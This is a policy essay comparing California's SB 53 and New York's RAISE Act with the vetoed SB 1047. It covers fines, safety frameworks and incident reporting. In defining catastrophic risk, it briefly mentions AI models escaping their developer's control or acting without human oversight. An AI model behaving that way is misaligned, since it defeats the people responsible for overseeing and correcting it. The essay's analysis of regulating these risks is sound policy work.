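# Whether state transparency laws for frontier AI consolidate safety practice or retreat from regulation

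## From the veto of SB 1047 to the first state laws on frontier AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are the first American state laws on catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI models. They require the largest AI developers to publish how they manage this risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and its requirements begin on January 1, 2027.

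Both laws followed the defeat of a stronger bill. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have required developers to meet safety duties before releasing a model and made them liable for certain harms. The later laws leave out both provisions. Supporters see these laws as consolidation because they made enforceable the safety practices that companies could previously drop at any time. Critics see a retreat because legislators accepted disclosure instead of rules about what developers may do.

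### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad body of data so that people can use it for many purposes. The same model may write software, draft a contract and answer a question about chemistry. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples from March 2025, though newer models have long since surpassed all three.

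Both states identify frontier models by counting the computing operations used to train them. Capability would be an awkward legal test, because a developer learns what a model can do only by training and testing it. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion calculations such as additions and multiplications. The total includes the computation a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by training in stages. The count is an imperfect proxy for danger. In its findings, the Legislature conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may also come to pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.

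"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning in both statutes, which combine a scale of harm with a list of ways in which the harm comes about. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have played one of three parts in it:

- It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
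- It carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.
- It escaped the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. A risk also does not count if it comes from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. Both laws therefore leave out much of what worries people about AI, including biased hiring software, election deepfakes, and a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to thousands of users one at a time.

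Legislators usually regulate a product after it has hurt people. Bommasani and colleagues gave a reason not to wait with powerful AI: some of its harms could be irreversible. They acknowledged that experts disagree about how likely such harms are, so they proposed counting modeling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence, as well as harms already observed.

### What companies had promised by 2024

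Before any state passed a frontier AI law, the leading companies had made public promises. The first set came in July 2023 in an agreement between the Biden administration and seven companies, which EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text of the agreement, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The companies promised to subject new models to red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company try to provoke dangerous behavior. They also promised to protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to publish a report on the capabilities and limits of each significant new release. The other commitments covered information sharing, rewards for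 people who find flaws, the labeling of AI-generated images and sound, research on bias and privacy, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The promises applied only to models more powerful than anything on the market at the time, so they did not cover GPT-4. Two years before SB 53, the declared plan was already to turn voluntary practice into law. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called them "only a first step" toward binding obligations.

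A second, more demanding set of commitments followed in May 2024 at an international summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including xAI, the French firm Mistral AI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai. The policy archive AGORA reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and state what it would do if a model crossed one. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could bring its risks below the thresholds, a promise that has no equivalent in SB 53.

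Each company was to put all this in a published safety framework before the next summit, in France. Some already had one, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* asked leading developers for frameworks "unless they have already done so." More companies had joined the list by February 2025.

Neither set of promises came with a regulator or a penalty. The Seoul signatories could also change their approach if they explained the change publicly. The two state legislatures found, in almost the same words, that major developers had made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers published information that was consistent or sufficient. These gaps in disclosure are the official justification for both laws, and neither legislature found that the frameworks themselves were too weak.

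### SB 1047 and the veto message

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 and described them in similar terms. He said SB 1047 was meant to codify safety testing that companies had already agreed to with President Biden and other leaders, CalMatters (2024) reported. His press release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, called the bill a "light touch" measure. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported it, and Meta opposed it. But the bill went well beyond disclosure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), it would have let the attorney general hold developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety and required developers to be able to shut their models down. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate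 accepted the Assembly's amendments 30 to 9 the next day, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the most expensive and largest models, while smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous or more so. He warned that this could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk environments, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, yet applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. Finally, he wanted better evidence, writing that the state should not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities."

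In his veto message, Newsom conceded a good deal to the bill's supporters. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted safety protocols, proactive guardrails and "severe consequences for bad actors." He rejected the view that the subject belonged to Washington, and said California might well be justified in acting alone, especially if Congress did nothing. He did not mention liability.

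These reasons are hard to reconcile with Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 a year later. SB 53 also selects models by the computation used to train them, and it adds a revenue test that further limits which developers have the heaviest duties. It gives no more weight than SB 1047 did to where people use a model. If the scope of SB 1047 had been the decisive fault, Newsom should have vetoed SB 53 for the same reason.

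Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53 are consistent if the weight of the duties mattered more to him than the choice of models. A law that promises only transparency is less likely to persuade the public that the state has the technology under control, and "stringent standards" on basic functions matter less when the standards are mostly about publication. SB 53 also requires a yearly review of its definitions, which partly meets the demand that regulation keep pace with the technology. However, Newsom wrote much less in his veto message about the weight of the duties than about the choice of models, and he left open whether he would have accepted heavier duties on better evidence.

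### The expert group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, the California Governor's Office announced in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) that three people would help the state develop evidence-based guardrails: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Their working group circulated a draft in March 2025 and published the final California Report on Frontier AI Policy on June 17.

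The report takes no position on any particular bill. It offers eight principles under the motto "trust but verify." The state would draw on what companies know about their own systems and have them publish it, and outsiders would be able to check companies' safety claims. Bommasani and colleagues judged that the industry had not settled on transparency norms and found "systemic opacity in key areas." They recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and independent evaluators, and a system for reporting harmful events after release. They thought thresholds such as a count of computing operations were imperfect but necessary, and advised the state to make them easy to revise.

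In another of its principles, the group warned that early choices in technology policy create lasting path dependencies, and it gave the early internet as an example. Defenders of a modest first law can cite this principle because existing institutions can grow, while critics can cite it because a weak design may also last.

By then, SB 53 was halfway through the legislature as a much smaller bill that protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* records that Wiener introduced it on January 7, 2025, and that the state Senate passed it on May 28. No senator voted against it. On July 9, three weeks after the experts reported, Wiener added duties to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents. His press release that day, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency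 Measure*, presents the additions as codifying the companies' voluntary commitments and links to the Seoul text. It also notes that the US Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI.

For part of the summer of 2025, SB 53 had stronger verification requirements than the final law does. Amendments in an Assembly committee would have made large developers hire independent auditors every year to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started in 2030, to give what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that the audit requirement was removed in the next version. The enacted law instead requires large developers to describe how they approach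 the use of third parties and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in an assessment, but they may report that they used none.

The Assembly passed the bill on September 12. The Senate gave its final approval the next day, by 29 votes to 8 according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto. He said the law "strikes that balance" between protecting communities and letting the industry thrive. The three leaders of the expert group were more cautious in their wording, welcoming a law that "moves us towards" the principles of their report, as quoted in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

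### New York's two signatures

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, on June 12, 2025, five days before the California experts published their final report. The original bill went further than the current law. The bill reached Governor Hochul only in December, after months of lobbying and negotiation.

Governor Hochul used a New York device known as the chapter amendment, in which the governor signs a bill instead of vetoing it, on the understanding that legislators will promptly pass a second bill that changes the first. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quoted her approval message of December 19, in which she wrote that the act as drafted would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity." They also reported that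 maximum penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, but that companies failed to extend the deadline for reporting an incident from 72 hours to as many as 15 days, California's figure.

Hochul signed the bill a week after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The sponsors said in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that it "sets a new floor for AI safety," but Berman and Oberfield thought it did not go substantively further than SB 53.

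The promised amendment, S. 8828, passed the Senate by 58 to 1 on January 28, 2026 and the Assembly on March 11, according to PolicyRisk's *S 8828*. Hochul signed it on March 27. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* is more than an amendment, since it repeals the article that legislators had approved in June and replaces it with a new one, whose definitions follow SB 53 almost word for word. It also moves the effective date from 90 days after enactment to January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) presents the changes as an alignment with California.

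The RAISE Act aligns closely but not completely with SB 53. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), called some provisions "a marked departure" from SB 53 and pointed to the 72-hour deadline. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the act at the developers' expense. The office's power to write rules, including rules that add reporting or publication requirements, is a less conspicuous difference but may matter more in the long run. Nobody in California has a comparable power to add duties under SB 53 without going back to the legislature. Berman and Oberfield's verdict, which predates the text of S. 8828, holds for the duties in the act but is less secure for any that the new office adds.

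### Who is covered, and from when

Three instruments do most of the work in the new laws:

- **Framework disclosure:** a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, its own account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk.
- **Incident reporting:** a developer must notify the state of any critical safety incident, a short list of events that includes a loss of control causing death or injury, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.
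- **Whistleblower protection:** a developer may not silence or punish employees responsible for managing these risks when they report a serious danger or a breach of the law, a protection that SB 53 provides and the final RAISE Act does not.

How much of this applies to a company depends on its training compute and revenue. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Both states use these figures and divide the main duties in the same way.

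| Every frontier developer must | A large frontier developer must also |
|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new model, giving basic facts such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions | Summarize in that report its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
| Report critical safety incidents | Send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models |
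| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Make no such statement about its compliance with its safety framework |
| | Write, publish and follow a safety framework |

In both California and New York, the main penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up with little revenue that trains a frontier model on investors' money must report a critical safety incident, but faces no fine under that clause if it fails to do so. For large developers, the maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. New York also limits its act to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

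SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, the date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027, so the only experience of these laws in operation comes from California and covers less than a year. California's agencies will also begin annual reports on January 1, 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will summarize incidents reported by developers, and the attorney general will summarize reports from whistleblowers, both without naming who made the reports. By the same date, the Department of Technology must advise whether SB 53's definitions still identify frontier AI, but only the legislature can change them.

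## What would count as consolidation and what as retreat

A law consolidates safety practice when it turns something companies already do voluntarily into a lasting duty that the state can enforce. A duty to do something no company has ever done may be a good idea, but it is new regulation rather than consolidation. The duty has to last because a company that can escape it by editing a document can drop the practice nearly as easily as before.

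Retreat means settling for weaker obligations than could have passed politically or than the danger required. Both judgments compare the law with a baseline, so people who agree on what every clause of SB 53 does can still disagree about whether it is a retreat because they use different baselines.

A statute can be both a consolidation and a retreat, because consolidation is measured against what companies were free to do before the law and retreat against what legislators might have required.

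*Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of events up to June 2026 from the Washington think tank CSIS, is an example of the consolidation reading. In it, Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta compared six state bills with the Seoul commitments, the European Union's code of practice for AI models and a proposal by Anthropic. They found four measures in all nine: a written safety framework, its publication, an assessment of each model's risks, and steps to reduce those risks. They called these "an emerging global baseline for responsible frontier AI oversight." They also observed that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice.

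Winshell (2025) read SB 53 as a retreat in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, a San Francisco Public Press report published as Newsom signed the bill. He wrote that California's elected leaders "weakened key provisions." The maximum fine had fallen from $10 million in the original draft to $1 million. A late amendment had also limited the duty to report stolen model weights to cases where someone was hurt. Winshell compared SB 53 with its own July draft, SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, which was still awaiting Hochul's decision. The comparison with New York is now outdated, since the final RAISE Act largely follows SB 53.

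These two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because Winshell compared SB 53 with other bills, while CSIS compared it mainly with company practice and foreign rules. CSIS also called the shared measures a "minimum common denominator" and doubted that requiring them would be enough in the long run.

### Four baselines

| Baseline | Where SB 53 stands |
|---|---|
| No law at all | Ahead. The largest developers now have duties that the state can enforce. |
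| What leading companies already did voluntarily | Ahead on what it covers. A large developer may no longer stop publishing a safety framework, but the law itself never requires one to hold back a dangerous model. |
| SB 1047 as passed | Behind. SB 53 sets no safety standard to meet before release and creates no liability for harm. |
| What the risks of 2026 call for | Behind, if those risks call for a power to stop a release. |

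Almost any enforceable duty improves on having no law, and there was no earlier state law to compare SB 53 with. A law could still fail this test if it removed protection that people already had, for instance by shielding companies that complied with it from ordinary negligence suits.

Voluntary practice is harder to establish, because companies promised more than they did. CSIS collected several scorecards of company practice. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. A tracker of the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. The graders chose their own criteria, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter rules, so the grades partly reflect the graders' views of what companies should do. The gap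 between promise and conduct still matters for judging SB 53, because the law omits some of what companies promised at Seoul but may require more than the weaker companies were doing.

Critics most often measure SB 53 against SB 1047. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so anyone who says that a stronger law was available has to argue that he would have signed something between the two bills. The obvious candidate is the July draft of SB 53, which required outside audits. Winshell tried to find out who had asked for the cuts. Wiener's spokesman said they came out of discussions that included the governor's office, technology companies and safety experts, but Wiener's staff would not say who was behind particular edits. So nobody outside those talks can say with confidence whether Newsom would have signed the bill with the audits in it.

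SB 1047 was also unusually strict. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time. A law can therefore require much less than SB 1047 and still resemble what other governments were asking for, although CSIS found that the European Union's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any state law does. California's SB 53 is broader than the state's earlier SB 1047 in one respect, because it added loss of control to the list of risks.

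The last baseline depends on a judgment about danger, and events have changed that judgment. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, to a limited set of vetted organizations. CSIS noted that the decision was consistent with Anthropic's Seoul promise, but that no authority could have compelled it and another company might have chosen differently. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) listed cyberattacks, biological misuse and autonomy among the concerns that newer systems raise, and reported early signs of AI speeding up its own development. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* concludes that a federal agency or a licensed private auditor should have to vet frontier models before release.

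If Third Way is right about what the risks require, SB 53 falls far short. Someone who thinks catastrophic harm is very unlikely could accept the same facts about Mythos and find disclosure sufficient. Calling SB 53 a retreat on this baseline is therefore mostly a claim about how dangerous AI is, and anyone who makes it should say what duty that danger calls for.

### Three invented statutes

Suppose every company in an industry voluntarily publishes a safety framework, tests each model for dangerous abilities before release, lets an outside laboratory check the results, and holds back any model that fails. Suppose also that last year the president vetoed a bill that would have required all this and added liability for harm, and that Congress is now considering three replacements.

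The Full Copy Act makes the four practices compulsory as they stand and lets the government fine a company that abandons them. No company does anything differently when the act takes effect, but it still counts as consolidation because a company that falls behind a rival can no longer skip the outside check to save a month. How much this helps depends on how likely companies were to drop the practices under pressure. If none ever would have, the act adds little except paperwork. The act is also a retreat from the vetoed bill because it leaves out liability.

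The Partial Copy Act requires only the framework and the tests, so it consolidates those two practices and leaves the others voluntary, as before. It might still cause a retreat in practice if companies came to treat the legal minimum as enough and dropped the rest, but evidence for this prediction would have to include companies that did so. SB 53 is closest to this act because it requires the framework but not outside evaluation or the Seoul promise to hold back dangerous models.

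The Copy and Cap Act repeats the Full Copy Act and adds one sentence forbidding states and cities from requiring more. That sentence does no harm while existing practice is adequate, but once practice falls behind the risks, states can't respond and only Congress can fix the law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) made a similar judgment about a real proposal, the Great American AI Act, which two members of Congress had released as a draft that June. He considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but still "net-negative as written" because it would displace so much state law. By the definitions used here, the Copy and Cap Act consolidates as much as the Full Copy Act on its first day, but it can become a retreat later without any change to its wording.

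### Layering and drift

Political scientists who study gradual change have explained how this happens. In the introduction to their 2005 book *Beyond Continuity*, Streeck and Thelen complained that scholars tended to understate how much institutions were changing, or to dismiss every change as a minor adjustment. Two patterns from this literature fit SB 53 well.

Layering is the addition of new rules on top of or beside existing ones. Mahoney and Thelen observe that it often happens when reformers are too weak to replace the old arrangement, which fairly describes Wiener's position after the veto. SB 53 left companies to write their own safety frameworks but added a legal duty to publish and follow them. New York has since added another layer, including an office that can write further rules. Each addition may be small, but small additions can accumulate into a large change. Thelen (2009),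 in *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies*, distinguishes incremental change that transforms an institution from incremental change that helps it survive. The modest size of SB 53 is therefore weak evidence about where it will lead.

Mahoney and Thelen define drift as "the changed impact of existing rules due to shifts in the environment." *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the American minimum wage as a simple example. Congress did not tie it to inflation, so it buys less each year unless Congress raises it, and opponents of a higher wage need only prevent a vote.

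The Full Copy Act could drift in the same way. Suppose that in its first year it requires companies to test their models shortly before public release, as they already do. Two years later, companies use their strongest models internally for months, writing code and running experiments, before releasing them. Every company still complies by testing before release, but the act doesn't cover the riskiest months. It would have consolidated good practice in its first year and fallen behind by its third, without anyone weakening its text.

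Several parts of SB 53 are vulnerable to drift. Its maximum fine is a fixed sum, which matters less to a company as its revenue grows. Its definition of a frontier model depends on a count of computing operations, and CSIS warned that more efficient training could give smaller models the same abilities. The California Legislature acknowledged a similar risk in its findings and left the remedy to a later law. But *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) explains that legislators prefer automatic updating, such as indexing to inflation, where they can get it, because blocking a revision is far easier than passing one in American politics. California reviews the definitions every year, but the review produces only advice.

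SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so when a company improves its framework, the law binds it to the improvement. This works somewhat like automatic updating and can help the requirements keep up with the technology, but it also means a company can weaken its obligations by weakening its framework. A statute that wrote today's best practice into its text would be hard to loosen but would quickly become outdated.

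A ban on stronger rules makes drift much harder to correct. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, Hacker (2004) describes a clause in a 1974 federal law on employee benefits that exempted health plans financed directly by employers from state regulation. Hardly anyone noticed it. Corporations then rushed to set up such plans, and as the number of uninsured Americans rose, the clause increasingly frustrated states' attempts to respond. Employers no longer had to win any argument about health care; they only had to keep the clause as it was. The Copy and Cap Act would put AI companies in the same position. Under the Full Copy Act, a state that saw the gap could add its own rules.

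Galvin and Hacker found that drift also increased demand for new rules in four areas of American social policy, but limited the forms those rules could take, since reformers had to work around the old rule still in place. Something like this increase in demand happened after Mythos. The White House had been trying to displace state AI laws, but CSIS reports that it briefly explored government review of models before release. In June it settled for a voluntary scheme.

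### Four questions for the evidence

The definitions leave four questions to settle with evidence. Whether SB 53 and the RAISE Act consolidate safety practice depends mostly on the first and third, while the second and fourth bear more on whether the laws are a retreat from regulation.

1. **Does the law bind?** A duty on paper binds little if nobody enforces it or the fine is trivial. Weak laws can also grow stronger in use. Mahoney and Thelen cite the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress made weak more or less by design in 1964. Its officials and civil rights groups brought cases, courts read the law broadly, and the result was one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. SB 53 offers less room for this, since only the attorney general can sue for its penalties.

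2. **Does it reveal what matters?** Companies could comply fully and still tell the public and the state nothing important that they did not already know. The test is whether serious events and serious weaknesses come to light because of the law. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, defended it to Winshell as "evidence-generating policy" that would help to target later regulation, and that defense fails if the evidence never arrives.

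3. **Can companies loosen what it binds them to?** Successive versions of the published frameworks should show whether companies have weakened their commitments since the law took effect, and whether the law made this harder or merely more visible.

4. **Does it help or hinder stronger law?** Hacker quotes a definition of welfare retrenchment by the political scientist Paul Pierson that includes changes to the political environment that make later cuts more likely. By analogy, a safety law could be a retreat because of what it does to the next bill. CSIS saw a possible "lock-in effect" in the way bills in New York and Massachusetts moved toward SB 53 once its final text was known. But CSIS also reported that Illinois had approved a bill with the compulsory outside evaluation that California removed.

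## What SB 1047 required and the later laws left out

"Liability", which critics of SB 53 often say California gave up when it replaced SB 1047, covers several things that the law treats separately. For example, a city can forbid a restaurant to open until its kitchen is safe, or let customers who get food poisoning recover money from the owner. It can also fine an owner who fails to post the latest hygiene grade, even if nobody falls ill. A city could adopt any of these rules without the others.

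SB 1047 relied mostly on pre-deployment duties, such as a rule against releasing a dangerous model, and on liability for harm, which the attorney general could enforce by suing. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act rely mostly on fines for failing to publish a safety framework or report an incident, although both also penalize a large developer that breaks its own published framework.

### What developers would have had to do

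The bill that reached Newsom's desk was the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train, as well as some expensive modifications of them. Its equivalent of catastrophic risk was "critical harm," which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or criminal conduct by a largely unsupervised model. Other harms of similar gravity also counted.

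Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a "safety and security protocol," the bill's name for a safety framework. The developer also had a duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the protocol had to set out procedures that would meet that duty if they worked. A company that followed a weak protocol could therefore still break the law. It would not break SB 53, which holds a company only to its own framework.

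"Reasonable care" comes from negligence law, where it means the care a sensible person would take in the same position. SB 1047 listed four factors, none of them conclusive, for a court to weigh in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

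The best-known provision barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could do such harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer needed no license and decided for itself whether the risk was acceptable. Within 30 days of release, it had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior.

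The same prohibition applied to a company's own use of a model, with exceptions for training, "reasonable evaluation" and compliance with the law. A developer that judged a model too dangerous for the public could not use it to write the company's software. SB 53 has no such prohibition and requires only disclosure about internal use.

A "full shutdown" meant stopping a model's training and turning off every copy the developer controlled. The protocol had to describe when the developer would do this, and the developer had to consider whether a sudden shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure that depended on the model.

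From January 1, 2026, an outside auditor with access to unredacted documents would have checked each developer's compliance every year. The developer would have had to publish the auditor's report, with redactions where necessary, and give the attorney general the full text on request. A state agency would have had until January 2027 to write the rules for these audits, so the first audits could have taken place before the rules existed.

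SB 1047 also placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. When a customer bought enough of it to train a covered model, the operator of the computing cluster had to identify the customer and find out how it was paying and whether it planned to train such a model. The operator also had to keep its records for seven years and be able to shut off the customer's access. Violations carried fines of $50,000 for the first and $100,000 for each later one. Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act has an equivalent.

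The attorney general could enforce all this in court by seeking an order to stop a violation, damages, and punitive damages for especially bad conduct. Courts could disregard a corporate structure that a company had set up to escape liability, and the bill voided contract terms that shifted this liability onto customers. The bill gave members of the public no new right to sue over injuries, but it preserved their existing rights.

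### The objections to SB 1047

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Winshell counted 165 companies and organizations registered against SB 1047, and that eight of California's representatives in Congress intervened in the debate. OpenAI was among the opponents and argued that the bill would chill the AI economy, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026).

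Many opponents complained that SB 1047's standards were vague. The bill did not say how much risk was "unreasonable," so a company could test a model, judge it safe, release it, and learn years later that a court disagreed. Supporters could answer that the law has never set a numerical standard of reasonable care for drivers or doctors either. The bill also required protocols clear enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed them, and it required a state agency to issue yearly guidance on preventing unreasonable risks.

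This answer is only partly convincing. Courts know what careful driving looks like because they have decided many thousands of cases about it, and in 2024 they had decided none about frontier models. The first few developers to face a lawsuit would have had few ways to know what the standard required. But this kind of vagueness usually shrinks as guidance and rulings accumulate. SB 53 avoided the problem by having no general standard of care, which gives up a lot to gain certainty.

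Another objection concerned open models, whose developers publish the weights so anyone can download and alter them. Fei-Fei Li, who later helped lead Newsom's expert group, argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that the bill would hold back open-source development, partly because of the shutdown requirement. The final text largely addressed the shutdown concern by requiring developers to shut down only the copies they controlled, not those running on other people's computers.

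The release bar was a more serious problem for open models because it covered "derivatives" as well as the original, including copies that other people had modestly altered. Before publishing weights, a developer would have had to consider what a stranger might do after removing the safeguards. The bill limited this responsibility by treating anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, as the developer of a new model, with duties of their own. Below those thresholds, the original developer would still have had to answer for foreseeable misuse.

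Supporters would say that this is right, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. Opponents would reply that the rule could end the open release of the most capable models, along with the research that depends on it. Better drafting could not have settled this dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether a company should be free to publish a model that it cannot make safe in other people's hands.

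In his veto message, Newsom objected to thresholds based on size. SB 1047 partly addressed this by having a state agency revise the computing threshold every year from 2027, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. However, the agency could not lower the $100 million minimum, which would only have risen with inflation. A dangerous specialized model that cost $5 million to train would have stayed outside the law whatever computing threshold the agency set. Newsom was right about this gap, but it is a reason to cover more models rather than to require less of the companies that train them.

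### The RAISE Act as New York first passed it

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was shorter than SB 1047 but kept its central prohibition. It barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm once in use. The bill left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its checks on cloud customers.

New York's bill would also have given the state more information than SB 53 does. Both let companies redact trade secrets from what they publish. Winshell reported that New York's attorney general and homeland security division could have read the redacted passages, except where federal law protected them, while SB 53 gave California's government no such right. A spokesman for the New York bill's Senate sponsor told him that companies would have to report incidents that showed an increased risk of critical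 harm, including some "that haven't yet led to harm."

Hochul's amendment removed the bar on deployment. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the one condition that a large developer must still meet before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. It must file a statement naming its owners, addresses and contacts, renew it every two years, and pay its share of the new oversight office's costs. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. This is technically a pre-deployment duty, but it concerns the company's identity, not its model's safety, so a developer that has filed could release a dangerous model without breaking this rule.

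### What the fines would have been

For a first violation, SB 1047 set a maximum fine of 10 percent of the cost, at market prices, of the computing power used to train the model. For each later violation, the maximum was 30 percent. If the computing power cost just over $100 million, slightly above the threshold for coverage, the maximum fines would be about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

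| Law | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for a later violation | What the fine punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | $10 million | $30 million | A violation that injures someone, damages or steals property, or imminently threatens public safety |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | $10 million | $30 million | A breach of the act's duties |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | Failing to publish or report, making false statements, or breaking one's own framework |
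| RAISE Act, final | $1 million | $3 million | Much the same as SB 53 |

For this model, New York's original fines match SB 1047's exactly, and the fines in the final laws are lower by 90 percent or more. But this is the cheapest model that SB 1047 would have covered. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power, SB 1047's maximum rises to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones, while the other figures in the table stay the same. SB 53's $1 million maximum is also less than a day's revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million a year, the lowest revenue that counts as large.

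Although SB 53 is the weaker law overall, it penalizes a simple failure to publish more heavily than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047's large fines applied only when a violation caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. A developer that never published its protocol but caused no such harm or threat could have faced a court order, but not the 10 percent fine. Under SB 53, the same developer could owe up to $1 million.

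Winshell divided SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty by the 50 victims in its definition of catastrophic risk and arrived at $20,000 per life. This treats a penalty for not disclosing as if it were liability for the deaths. A company that published and reported everything required, told the truth and followed its framework would owe nothing under SB 53, even if its model killed 50 people. Other law would determine what it owed the victims' families, and that could be far more than $1 million.

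### How much liability survives

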